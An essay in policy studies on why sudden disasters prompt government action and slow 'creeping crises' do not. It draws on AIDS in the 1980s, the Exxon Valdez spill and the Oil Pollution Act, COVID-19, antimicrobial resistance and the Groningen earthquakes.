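# Focusing events, creeping crises and gradual threats that never trigger mobilization

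## Why some dangers provoke a response and others do not

The size of a harm is a poor guide to whether a society will act on it. Some dangers bring new laws, money and institutions within months, while others bring very little even though they visibly kill more people. Scholars of public policy describe this contrast with two concepts. A focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare and harmful event, such as an earthquake or an oil spill, that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. A creeping crisis is a threat that builds slowly while attention to it comes and goes and the authorities do too little. The first concept comes from research on how problems get onto the agenda, the short list of problems that the public, the media or a government is attending to at a given time, and the second comes from research on crisis management.

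### AIDS before and after the summer of 1985

In the early years of the AIDS epidemic in the United States, the reaction lagged far behind the harm. A bulletin of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, described the first cases in June 1981. The New York Times published seven stories about the epidemic in its first 19 months. In *Notes for the Next Epidemic*, Timothy Cook (1991) takes that count from the journalist David Shaw and compares it with the newspaper's coverage of Legionnaires' disease, a then-unknown illness that killed 29 people after a convention in Philadelphia in 1976. The Times published 62 stories about that outbreak in two months, 11 of them on the front page. By the time AIDS made the front page for the eleventh time, the country had more than 12,000 cases and 5,000 deaths.

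Officials were no quicker to respond. In February 1985, leaders in Washington rejected the CDC's first plan for preventing AIDS. Donald Francis, the epidemiologist who had led the work on it, later recalled a superior telling him about the rejection, "Look pretty and do as little as you can," according to Joseph Bennington-Castro's history of the epidemic for the History Channel.

On July 25, 1985, a hospital in Paris disclosed that the film star Rock Hudson had AIDS. More than 10,000 other Americans had already been diagnosed. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) counted stories about the disease in three large newspapers and on three television networks, and found an average of about 14 a month before that July and 143 a month afterwards. A statistical search for the sharpest change in coverage identified the same month. President Reagan, a friend of Hudson's, first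 mentioned AIDS in public on September 17, in answer to a reporter. Hudson died on October 2, and the same day Congress voted nearly $190 million for AIDS research, $70 million more than the administration had asked for. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) say that the administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown crisis only when Hudson died, though these dates indicate that the change began with the news of his illness.

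Hudson was not the only cause of the jump in coverage. In August 1985 Ryan White, a 13-year-old in Indiana with AIDS, became the centre of a dispute over whether children with the disease could attend school, and the six outlets ran 117 stories about him in four months, against 74 about Hudson. Congress had already been roughly doubling its AIDS budget every year since 1983. Rogers and colleagues found that the budget followed the number of cases (a correlation of 0.88) more closely than the number of news stories (0.59). Two series that both climb for years will correlate whatever the cause, so the closer match with cases is weak evidence of why Congress spent the money. But the budget's growth before 1985 rules out the claim that Hudson's illness started the funding.

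AIDS also differed from Legionnaires' disease in both its pace and its victims. The epidemic was slow. Its first known victims in the United States were mostly gay men, whom many editors did not regard as part of their audience, while the Legionnaires were middle-aged, middle-class and white. Cook gives weight to both differences, but this pair of cases cannot show how much of the neglect came from the pace of the epidemic and how much from prejudice against its victims.

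### Scarce attention

Some dangers provoke no response partly because attention is scarce. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, starts from the fact that governments face more problems than they have time or money for, so most must wait. The news has even less room. Rogers and colleagues estimate that an issue usually stays in the news for less than a month. It drops out when reporters have nothing new to say about it, whether or not anyone has solved it. Scientific journals, by contrast, keep publishing about a disease until researchers have some sort of answer, so a slow epidemic suits them much better than it suits the evening news. Cook makes the same point about droughts and famines, which reporters find harder to cover than floods even when they kill more people.

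The dangers people read about differ greatly and consistently from those that kill them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the news coverage each one received. Heart disease made up 29% of the deaths and 4.1% of The New York Times's coverage, according to *What do we die of?* (2025), a short account of the comparison in the Catalan newspaper Ara. Terrorism made up less than 0.001% of the deaths and 18% of the coverage. The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a study by Calvin Isch of 823,406 news articles from 1999 to 2020, which also found too much coverage of sensational risks and too little of chronic ones.

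Some evidence suggests that priorities and budgets follow the same pattern as news coverage, although coverage measures only attention and heart disease hardly lacks hospitals or research money. In *It doesn't happen how you think, it is very complex!* (2023), officials and scientists in India said that anthrax outbreaks, which kill many animals quickly, bring angry calls to politicians. Brucellosis, a livestock disease that also infects people and disables them slowly, does far more damage overall but brings few such calls. *Political priority in the global fight against non–communicable diseases* (2012) reported that long-lasting illnesses such as heart disease and cancer imposed the world's heaviest disease burden but received less than 3% of health aid to low- and middle-income countries.

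### How a problem gets onto the agenda, and how it leaves

The most widely used account of how governments come to take up a problem comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon pictured three streams that run through government more or less independently. The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for policymakers' attention. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that a condition can gain attention through indicators (worsening statistics), feedback on existing programmes or a focusing event. The policy stream consists of proposals that experts, officials and campaigners have already worked out. The politics stream consists of the balance of parties, the pressure of interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood. Now and then the three come together in a policy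 window, a short period in which a problem has people's attention, a workable proposal exists and those in power have a reason to adopt it. Kingdon called the people who put time and money into joining the streams "policy entrepreneurs". They often do this by attaching a solution they already favour to a problem that has just become prominent.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most policy windows close before anyone can use them. Attention tends to shift before anyone can design a policy from scratch, so the proposal has to be ready beforehand. The AIDS case fits this fairly well. The CDC had a prevention plan in early 1985, and the indicators had been getting worse for almost four years, but the politics stream was closed to it. Five months later the problem had the public's attention, but the plan's best chance of being heard had already passed.

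Kingdon's model says more about how windows open than about what happens to a problem over the following years. For that, researchers often go back to an older essay by the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to domestic problems in the United States moves through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage the condition is bad, often at its worst, and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not paying attention.
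2. Some dramatic series of events, or another cause, brings "alarmed discovery", together with great confidence that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes in part from arrangements that benefit many of them. Drivers cause smog and congestion, and drivers also like having cars.
4. Interest declines, as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the subject away, and others get bored. By this time a newer problem is usually entering its own second stage.
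5. In the post-problem stage the issue lingers with occasional revivals of interest, and the institutions set up at its height carry on working.

According to Downs, not every problem goes through the issue-attention cycle, and those that do tend to share three traits: most people do not suffer from the problem, the arrangements that cause it bring real benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

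AIDS doesn't fit the theory neatly, because coverage stayed high for years after 1985. Rogers and colleagues explain this by dividing the subject into 13 smaller ones, such as children with AIDS, civil rights and medical research. Each rose and fell much as Downs would predict, but as one faded another took its place, which kept AIDS in the news. A slow problem can therefore hold attention if it keeps producing new angles. Downs's fifth stage, in which a brief burst of attention can leave an agency behind, has also held up in part. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with the activity of government organizations and found that the activity peaked during the height of concern or just after it.

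The cycle explains much less about problems that never leave the first stage. Downs says dramatic events "or other reasons" move problems out of that stage, but does not explain why some remain there for decades.

### Crises as people perceive them and as instruments measure them

The word "crisis" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters for slow threats. In the standard definition, by Uriel Rosenthal, Michael Charles and Paul 't Hart, a crisis exists when political and administrative leaders perceive a threat to a society's core values or life-sustaining systems and believe they must deal with it urgently and under deep uncertainty. Threat, urgency and uncertainty are all perceptions here, so a slow threat can kill many people without being a crisis if nobody in authority feels that it requires immediate action.

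Researchers who study disasters and infrastructure mostly define a crisis differently, as a real process that can do serious damage. They can measure it whether or not anyone is worried, for example by the depth of a flood or the number of cases in an epidemic. By this definition, AIDS was a crisis in the United States from 1981 or earlier, while by the first definition it became one around 1985 or later.

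Defining a crisis by perception helps predict what governments will do, but it rules out saying that a government missed a crisis. Defining it by measurement allows that judgement but doesn't explain why the government missed it. Boin and colleagues therefore use both definitions, tracking how far a threat has developed and, separately, how much attention politicians, the media and the public give it. They call a case a creeping crisis when the threat has developed well ahead of the attention it gets.

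### Attention, demand and response

Even when people eventually notice a danger, they may not act on it. A society "waking up" to a danger can mean at least three things. Attention means that people know about the threat and are thinking about it. Demand means that they want someone to do something about it. An effective response is action that reduces the harm. Mobilization, in which people and institutions commit effort and resources to a shared threat, goes beyond attention and demand, but it can still fall short of an effective response if the effort goes to the wrong place or comes too late.

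Most Americans had heard of AIDS years before there was serious public pressure on the government to act. By April 1983, 81% of Americans in a national survey had heard of the disease, yet polls that year found relatively little concern that it would reach epidemic proportions. Cook dates serious public pressure to the period after the summer of 1985, when people began to think that the disease could reach their own world. The share who called AIDS the country's most important health problem rose from 31% in late 1985 to 70% in April 1987, and by early 1987 about two-thirds thought that the government was spending too little on it. Reagan gave no speech on the subject until spring 1987. After ten years, Cook judged the response "too little, too late". Research funding had grown to about as much as heart disease or cancer received, but prevention and education, which mattered most in the absence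 of a fully effective treatment, remained patchy.

Some threats stall at the first or second step. School shootings in the United States dominate the agenda but seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the conflict over issues like guns, in which each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep out the other side's. Even a new law doesn't prove that the response was effective, because in many laws that follow disasters, legislators just give existing programmes more money without asking whether those programmes work.

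Researchers in global health have a stricter test, which separates talk from action. *Prioritizing Surgical Care on National Health Agendas*, following Jeremy Shiffman and Stephanie Smith, defines a health problem as having political priority when leaders express sustained concern about it, governments enact policies that offer widely supported strategies against it, and funding is in proportion to its severity. The third requirement is the hardest to meet, and it ties the response to the size of the harm. A count of headlines or speeches can mislead because a government can meet the first requirement for years while failing the other two.

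### A threat with no obvious moment of alarm

The dangers discussed so far all cause deaths, illness or damage that someone can count. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case. Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave this name in 2025 to a possible long-run effect of artificial intelligence, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. Each replacement might look reasonable to those who make it, and there may never be a day when the loss becomes news.

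Whether people would act against such a threat depends on whether the stakes feel clear to them. According to one explanation, the stakes feel clear when the harm is noticeable, its cause can be identified, and a substitute is available.

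## Focusing events and policy change

A sudden disaster makes a harm noticeable at once and often points to a cause, so many scholars expect disasters to bring reform. Several well-known American laws seem to support this view, and *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in Natural Resources and Environment, names three. Congress created Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste, after contamination was discovered at Love Canal in New York State. It passed a law on chemical emergencies after the disaster at Bhopal in India, and a law on oil spills after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The political scientist Thomas Birkland did much to turn this pattern into a testable theory.

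### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for three things: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and the personal experience of a policymaker. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the cost of high-tech medicine because people were already vaguely worried about it. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues for limiting the term to crises and disasters. A disaster happens at a particular time and place, so researchers can compare the agenda before and after it. Symbols and personal experiences have no such date, and campaigners constantly promote new symbols. A disaster can also force a subject onto the agenda even when powerful groups would rather keep it off.

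In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, Birkland set out five conditions for an event to qualify:

- **Suddenness.** The event comes with little or no warning, so nobody can plan it for political advantage and defenders of the existing policy have no time to prepare. An oil leak that goes on for decades, like the one under the Guadalupe Dunes in California, does not qualify however much oil escapes.
- **Rarity.** People already expect common events and have got used to them.
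- **Harm, or a sign of harm to come.** The second half of this condition lets in near misses. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did no visible damage, but it suggested what a worse accident might do.
- **Concentration in a place or a group.** A plane crash kills many people at one spot, while car accidents kill people a few at a time all over the country. Aviation therefore produces more focusing events than driving does, although flying is safer.
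- **Simultaneous discovery.** The public and policymakers learn of the event at nearly the same time. Officials who knew about it first could play it down or have an explanation ready.

An event can meet all five conditions and still change nothing. Birkland calls events that meet them "potential" focusing events because nobody can know how much attention an event will draw until afterwards. In his own work, he looked for effects over the two years after an event. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers used the name only for events that had changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change the agenda would be true by definition. Choosing events by their features lets researchers also count the ones that didn't change the agenda.

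### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

On March 24, 1989, the Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The oil spread over 1,300 miles of shoreline and killed or injured more than 250,000 seabirds, according to government estimates in E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes*. The accident met all of Birkland's conditions and led to a law seventeen months later. The steps between the spill and the law illustrate how focusing events are supposed to change policy.

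News coverage came first, and Birkland argues that the spill owed much of its impact to television pictures of oiled animals in what Americans saw as untouched wilderness. The same accident in an industrial harbour might have seemed like minor further damage to an already polluted coast, and twenty years earlier broadcasters would have struggled to get the pictures out so fast. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (Lugos and Gruppi, 2026) studied 126,602 online news articles and found that coverage of sudden events surges and then gradually falls back towards its earlier level. Opponents of a new law can therefore gain by waiting for coverage to fade.

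Groups that want policy change usually try to draw more people into a dispute, while groups that benefit from existing policy try to contain it. Birkland saw both strategies in testimony to Congress after the Exxon Valdez spill. Environmental groups testified much more often than before and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did testify, they discussed oil spills in general and avoided linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez.

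Before an accident can lead to a law, someone also has to identify a policy failure. Possible causes of the spill included lax regulation of tankers, a careless crew and the country's demand for oil. Each implied a different remedy, and Congress was unlikely to pass a law to curb demand. The lack of federal money for cleanup was easy to document. In *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, Walter Jones (1989), who chaired the House committee on merchant shipping and fisheries, noted that the main federal fund for cleaning up spills held $7.3 million that June. Exxon had already spent more than $200 million in Prince William Sound.

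Jones also had a proposal ready. He had introduced his bill on March 16, eight days before the accident, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by NOAA, the federal agency for oceans and weather. Earlier versions went back to 1975. The House had passed one in five Congresses and the Senate had passed one twice, but the two chambers never agreed. Jones mainly blamed a dispute over whether a federal law should override the states' own oil spill laws and funds. In 1986 Congress had approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for a national fund, on condition that it later passed a law to set up the fund, but it then failed to pass that law.

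The spill helped settle the dispute against Jones. In June 1989 his committee voted 26 to 16 for his amendment, which would have overridden state liability laws. But in November the full House voted 279 to 143 to let states keep stricter rules. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* reported that the spill and President Bush's new emphasis on the environment appeared to have weakened the oil industry's influence. The House then passed the whole bill by 375 to 5.

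Even so, the bill stalled for months while negotiators from the two chambers tried to reconcile their versions. *Watching Washington: Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990), published in the industry's trade press that June, reported that oil lobbyists thought the delay was helping them. Then tankers had accidents off New York and Galveston, and pressure on Congress rose again. The negotiators agreed on July 26, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990). Both chambers passed the bill without a vote against it, and Bush signed it on August 18. The Act greatly increased what spillers could owe and set up a compensation fund. It also led shipowners to replace thousands of single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones over the next 25 years, E&E News reports.

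### How much the spill explains

Large spills had coincided with a ready bill before. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons of oil, not much less than the Exxon Valdez later would. The House passed Jones's bill the following September by 322 to 59, but the Senate did not pass its version until October 1978, ten days before the session ended, which left no time to reconcile the two versions. In 1979 the Ixtoc I oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez spill. By then Love Canal had turned Congress's attention to toxic waste. The law Congress passed in 1980 left out oil spills and took over the name "Superfund", which people had first used for the proposed oil fund.

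Therefore, neither the amount of oil spilled nor the existence of a bill explains why it passed in 1990. The spill's location and the pictures of it probably mattered, but other things had changed too. The Reagan administration had opposed the bill from 1981 until 1984, while the Bush administration was more willing to act. Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, rejects the popular view that the Exxon Valdez alone produced the Act and argues that crises combine with other short- and long-term factors, which can help or hinder change. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous vote partly to three more spills, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas, within 24 hours in June 1989. The Exxon Valdez broke a deadlock over a bill that already had wide support rather than creating the demand for one.

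### Disasters with and without organized advocates

*After Disaster* compared oil spills with earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. Birkland recorded each event's size, for example in deaths or property damage, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He then measured how much the agenda on that subject grew afterwards. His statistical models covered how much people talked about an event but not what they said, so he also studied who testified to Congress and how they described the problem.

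Disasters differed in which groups were ready to use them to push for policy change. Few citizens' groups campaign about earthquakes or hurricanes between disasters, which the political scientist Peter May called "policies without publics". Earthquakes at least had a community of scientists and engineers who could press for stronger buildings and better research after each disaster. The equivalent community for hurricanes was much weaker, so Congress paid attention mainly to relief for the victims. Oil spills and nuclear accidents had organized advocates on both sides, who fought over what each event meant.

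Organized opponents do not always behave alike. The nuclear industry was much readier to talk to Congress about Three Mile Island than the oil industry was to talk about the Exxon Valdez. Birkland gives two reasons. Nuclear power was already bitterly divisive by the late 1970s. The accident had also apparently killed nobody, so the nuclear industry could present it as proof that its layers of safety equipment worked, while the oil industry could make no such claim about beaches covered in oil.

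Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, political scientists who traced the history of the American nuclear power industry, found that its political support had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Many Americans nonetheless believe that the accident ended the industry's growth, which also shows how easily people credit an event with too much.

A comparison of four kinds of disaster can't isolate the effect of organized advocacy. People can blame and sue the owner responsible for an oil spill, but an earthquake has no owner. This difference would affect the politics even if both kinds of disaster had equally strong advocates.

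Birkland first assumed that a focusing event clarifies the causes of a problem and so narrows the debate. He now expects a disaster to widen the debate at first, as every group attaches its favourite solution to it, and the options to shrink later as costs and legal limits become clear. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 got weapons past airport checkpoints and broke into unlocked cockpits, but the debate afterwards covered almost every aviation security idea that experts had been discussing for years. Congress passed the Patriot Act, much of which conservatives had long wanted, before the official commission on the attacks was set up. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, journalists and politicians blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, two of the few measures that were within its power and politically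 possible. In both cases, the available remedies shaped the response at least as much as any finding about the cause.

### Do disasters improve policy in general?

Case studies of famous disasters are a risky basis for a general rule because researchers tend to choose disasters that led to policy change. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between natural hazards and policy change across 85 countries. They measured policy using government reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international agreement on reducing the risk from natural hazards. Each government scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 goals, such as early warning and public education. They calculated change as a country's average score for 2011–2015 minus its average for 2007–2011.

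For the disasters, they used an international database of 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011. They averaged each country's number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses over 2007–2011, then divided each average by the country's long-term average. A result above 1 meant the country had suffered more than usual. This comparison suits the theory, which predicts change after events that are exceptional for the place where they happen. For example, a storm that is routine in the Philippines might be a national shock elsewhere.

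About three-quarters of the countries reported better policy in the second period. But those that had suffered unusually many or severe disasters improved no more than the others, and often slightly less. The result held across the four measures of exposure, different long-term averages and different types of hazard. It suggests how case studies can mislead. When most countries are improving anyway, a researcher who visits one after an earthquake will probably find progress and may credit the earthquake for it.

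Individual countries varied widely. Chile's economic losses were about 5.5 times its thirty-year average, and it reported the second-largest improvement. Japan's losses were 3.4 times its average, largely because of the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but it reported no change. Swaziland (now Eswatini) reported the largest improvement, although disasters had affected fewer people there than usual.

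Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that governments scored themselves, although they checked the two highest scorers against published research and note that a government gained nothing by inflating its score. Disasters also expose weaknesses, so officials may give themselves lower scores just as they begin to improve. The scores miss some reforms too. For example, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 after the tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant, but a scale for natural hazards would hardly register that. The database includes any event that killed ten people or affected a hundred, and few of those would meet Birkland's conditions. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that disasters generally lead to better preparation, but weaker evidence about whether rare, shocking ones do.

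Some disasters may even set policy back. Galanis et al. (2026) built an economic model in which a sufficiently severe disaster makes people more worried about climate change and more eager for action, while the government passes fewer measures to cut emissions. They call this "defocusing", and in the model the shortfall can last a decade. They illustrate it with the storms that struck Western Europe in 1990, though one group of storms is weak evidence for a general rule. In the most exposed countries, public concern rose but climate legislation slowed over the following ten years compared with other countries.

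### Crises that go on for years

Birkland's conditions suit earthquakes and tanker accidents better than slower dangers. In 2020 many commentators called the COVID-19 pandemic a focusing event, and DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked it against his definition. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, since the United States had weeks of warning, and it was not concentrated in one place. The public and officials also did not discover it at the same time. American health agencies were working on the virus in the first week of January, while widespread news coverage began only in February and March.

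Yet the pandemic dominated the agenda as completely as any focusing event could. The researchers counted mentions of new diseases in The New York Times and the congressional record for each quarter from 1995 to 2020, and compared them with the number of cases worldwide. COVID-19 had by far the largest effect on both. But attention was not proportional to cases. An increase of about eight human cases of avian influenza in a quarter was associated with roughly a third more entries in the congressional record, probably because experts feared what that virus might become.

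Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a relief package of about $2 trillion. Almost all paid for testing, care and economic support or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that a continuing emergency leaves legislators little time to draw lessons, though their study ended during the pandemic's first year.

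They propose sorting crises by how fast the signs of trouble build up and how long the effects last:

| Build-up | Duration | Example | Typical response in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Short | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention |
| Slow | Long | Avian influenza | Preparation for a possible emergency |
| Fast | Short | Most natural disasters; SARS in 2003 | A burst of attention and limited lessons |
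| Fast | Long | COVID-19 | Repeated chances to pass laws, mostly for relief |

This revision matters for slow threats because it replaces the sharp division between sudden events and worsening statistics with a continuum. A danger that has built up for years can behave like a focusing event if the numbers begin to climb quickly. During the pandemic, milestones such as the 100,000th death drew more attention than the daily counts. But the avian influenza case shows that governments sometimes prepare while the numbers are still low, so a slow build-up does not always mean neglect.

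### When events stop focusing attention

Theories of focusing events also assume that people will keep reacting to disasters as they did before. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) questions this, using Google searches to track public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year each. Six of the hurricanes came before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower for the storms during and after the pandemic than for the earlier ones. The paper argues that political polarization and the flood of information and misinformation that came with the pandemic weakened both the events and the stories that campaigners tell about them.

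Six storms in each period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in where they land. People may also have changed how they look for news, so fewer searches may not mean less concern. Searches also measure only attention. The decline gives reason to doubt that old patterns still hold, but it does not yet establish why.

Repetition alone could make events either less or more likely to change policy. Birkland suspects that events stop focusing attention once they become frequent. Kingdon thought that two disasters close together could persuade people that they were seeing a trend, and research cited by DeLeo and colleagues finds that experience from several events opens more policy windows than any single event does. Timing may partly explain the difference. The tanker accidents of 1989 and 1990 came within months of each other while a bill was waiting in Congress,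 so each gave the bill's supporters another reason to press for a vote. Hurricanes come every year, usually with no such bill pending, and people who live with them can come to see them as a normal part of the season.

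## Creeping crises

A slow threat can produce sudden, shocking incidents without anyone dealing with the threat itself. For years, experts warned that Dutch criminals had become major players in the world drug trade and were growing more violent, but politicians did not make organized crime a priority. Then, in September 2019, an assassin killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer representing a witness against a gang leader, outside his home in Amsterdam. The next day, politicians were calling for a new approach. The murder had most of the features of a focusing event, but the problem behind it had been growing for years. Boin and colleagues treat cases like this as creeping crises, and their 2020 paper tried to define the term in a way researchers could use.

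### The parts of the definition

They define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space. Precursor events foreshadow it, political and public attention to it varies, and the authorities address it "impartially or insufficiently". "Impartially" is evidently a slip for "partially". *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021), a book of case studies, repeats the word but two pages later describes the same feature as a "partial or insufficient response".

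Antimicrobial resistance, one of the book's cases, illustrates each part. Bacteria that survive a course of antibiotics pass on whatever protected them, so the more people use a drug, the less well it works. This threatens medicine in general, because common operations become dangerous if doctors can't treat the infections that follow them. In the book's chapter on resistance, Alina Engström cites a 2016 estimate of 700,000 deaths a year, rising to 10 million by 2050. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project estimated in The Lancet in 2024 that resistant infections directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played some part in 4.71 million. Its forecast for 2050 was lower than the earlier one, at 1.91 million direct deaths a year.

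Antibiotic resistance built up over decades. Between 1940 and 1960 researchers found new antibiotics about as fast as bacteria became resistant to the old ones. Drug companies then turned to more profitable medicines, and between 1987 and 2011 nobody discovered a new class of antibacterials. Meanwhile, doctors prescribed antibiotics just in case, and farmers gave them to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Resistance also spreads between regions. In 2007 doctors in India first detected a gene that makes bacteria resistant to one of the last-resort antibiotics. By 2010 it was in surface water in Indian cities, and it has since turned up in the High Arctic, where hardly anyone lives.

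The precursor events are outbreaks of drug-resistant infections. In the early 2000s a resistant strain of Klebsiella, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia, spread through New York City and then the rest of the country. It reached France in 2005 in a patient previously hospitalized in New York. In 2006 it swept through Israel's health system, where the ministry of health had no means of detecting it. Between 2016 and 2018 Pakistan reported 8,188 typhoid cases, of which 5,274 were extensively drug-resistant.

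Attention has not followed these outbreaks closely. The World Health Organization (WHO) passed a resolution on resistance in 1998, and its members agreed on a global plan in 2015. The G7, the United Nations and the G20 all took up the subject between 2015 and 2017. Newspapers have written about "killer superbugs" since about 1997. Engström found that the warnings only occasionally coincided with outbreaks, and that after two decades of awareness campaigns many people still believed antibiotics cure viral infections. Few governments, including those of rich countries, had acted meaningfully on the international plans.

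The word "precursor" fits this case awkwardly because it implies that the real crisis is still to come. More than a million people die every year, so one could equally say that the crisis has arrived and the outbreaks are just the part people notice.

### Older and neighbouring ideas

Boin and colleagues take over an earlier typology, by Paul 't Hart and Boin, which sorts crises by how quickly they begin and end:

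| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
| **Slow onset** | Cathartic | Slow-burning |

The Cuban Missile Crisis was fast-burning, with a clear beginning and end. A long-shadow crisis also starts suddenly, but its effects or the disputes over it drag on. A cathartic crisis builds up slowly, then peaks and ends quickly. The 2020 paper treats "creeping" and "slow-burning" as the same thing. The 2021 book calls them only similar, and adds that the apparent peak of a creeping crisis may be a precursor to something worse.

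Policy researchers also distinguish creeping crises from wicked problems, chronic problems and slow-onset crises. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's 1973 term "wicked problem" describes a problem that people widely recognize but policymakers find very hard to solve. In a creeping crisis, people do not yet agree that they face a serious threat. Unlike chronic problems such as poverty and congested roads, which are familiar, a creeping crisis is new and uncertain, and could mobilize a whole society if people came to feel threatened by it. Researchers can trace a slow-onset crisis to a particular starting point, after which it gets steadily worse, but a creeping crisis has no clear beginning and may stall, recede or jump to another country.

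These boundaries are hard to maintain. The 2020 paper gives inequality as an example of a chronic problem, but the book's preface lists growing inequality among the neglected threats that prompted the research. Climate change, given as an example of a creeping crisis, fits the description of a wicked problem at least as well, since most governments have agreed for decades that it is serious.

The idea of a slow, unnoticed build-up is older than this definition. In the 1990s the political scientist Michael Glantz wrote about "creeping environmental problems", such as the drying of the Aral Sea, in which the change in any one year is too small to prompt action. Earlier, the sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters have an incubation period, when small errors pile up inside an organization because they don't match its ideas about what could go wrong, or because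 the people who notice them fail to tell the people who could act. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) added that when the parts of a system depend closely on each other, a small fault in one part can spread to the rest before operators understand it.

Boin and colleagues apply Turner's concept of incubation to whole societies. This changes what needs explaining, because Turner described organizations that failed to recognize the danger, whereas experts in most of the 2021 book's cases had recognized it and were saying so.

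### Why a visible threat persists

The book covers eight cases, including the WannaCry cyberattack, the European border crisis of 2015 and the first months of COVID-19 in the Netherlands and Sweden. In each case, Boin and colleagues found an established network of experts who seemed to understand the threat. They conclude that governments lacked the will to act far more than they lacked knowledge.

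Creeping crises fail to trigger mobilization partly because their symptoms are scattered. A drug-resistant infection in Norway and a typhoid outbreak in Pakistan look like separate events, and different people deal with them. Experts who see the connection usually describe the danger in probabilities with wide margins of error, which is honest but rarely moves people to act.

Handling an incident well can make the underlying problem easier to ignore. After a near miss at a busy airport, investigators may identify an inattentive controller without anyone asking whether too many planes use the airport. Hospitals contain an outbreak of resistant bacteria, and local leaders turn to other matters. The WannaCry attack spread through a flaw in operating systems that the US National Security Agency had known about and kept secret. Much of the attention afterwards went to the agency's conduct, and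 less went to how easily such an attack could disable critical industries.

Officials may also have reasons to keep quiet. Anyone who calls a long-standing threat a crisis invites the question of why nobody acted sooner, and takes on responsibility for fixing it. Politicians can often expect the worst effects to come after they leave office. It is also seldom clear whose job it is to handle a creeping crisis. Risk managers handle dangers that everyone has agreed to guard against and emergency managers handle emergencies, but a creeping crisis is neither. Antimicrobial resistance involves doctors, patients, farmers, drug companies and several government departments, and each can say that the others should act.

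Dependence is probably the hardest of these obstacles to remove. A society may recognize a creeping crisis and still decide to live with it, treating only the flare-ups, because ending it would mean giving up something people need. For example, using antibiotics breeds resistance, but a family without clean water will not give up a cheap medicine that can keep a child healthy today.

The Dutch province of Groningen offers some evidence on how much dependence matters, because dependence weakened there while the threat continued. A joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil began extracting gas from a huge field there in 1963. The gas heated homes in four countries, and at its peak in the 1980s it supplied about 18% of the Dutch state's revenue. When people in the region felt tremors, ministers suggested that the cause was fighter jets breaking the sound barrier. In 1993 an official study concluded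 that gas extraction could cause earthquakes, but put their maximum magnitude at 3.3. Later studies raised that estimate to 3.8 and then 3.9.

In August 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 led to about 2,500 damage claims. The mining regulator advised the government to cut production as soon as possible. The minister ordered 14 more studies instead, and by late 2013 the field was producing a record amount of gas. The government decided to shut the field down only after another earthquake in January 2018. At magnitude 3.4, it was weaker than the 2012 earthquake and no stronger than one in a neighbouring province in 1997.

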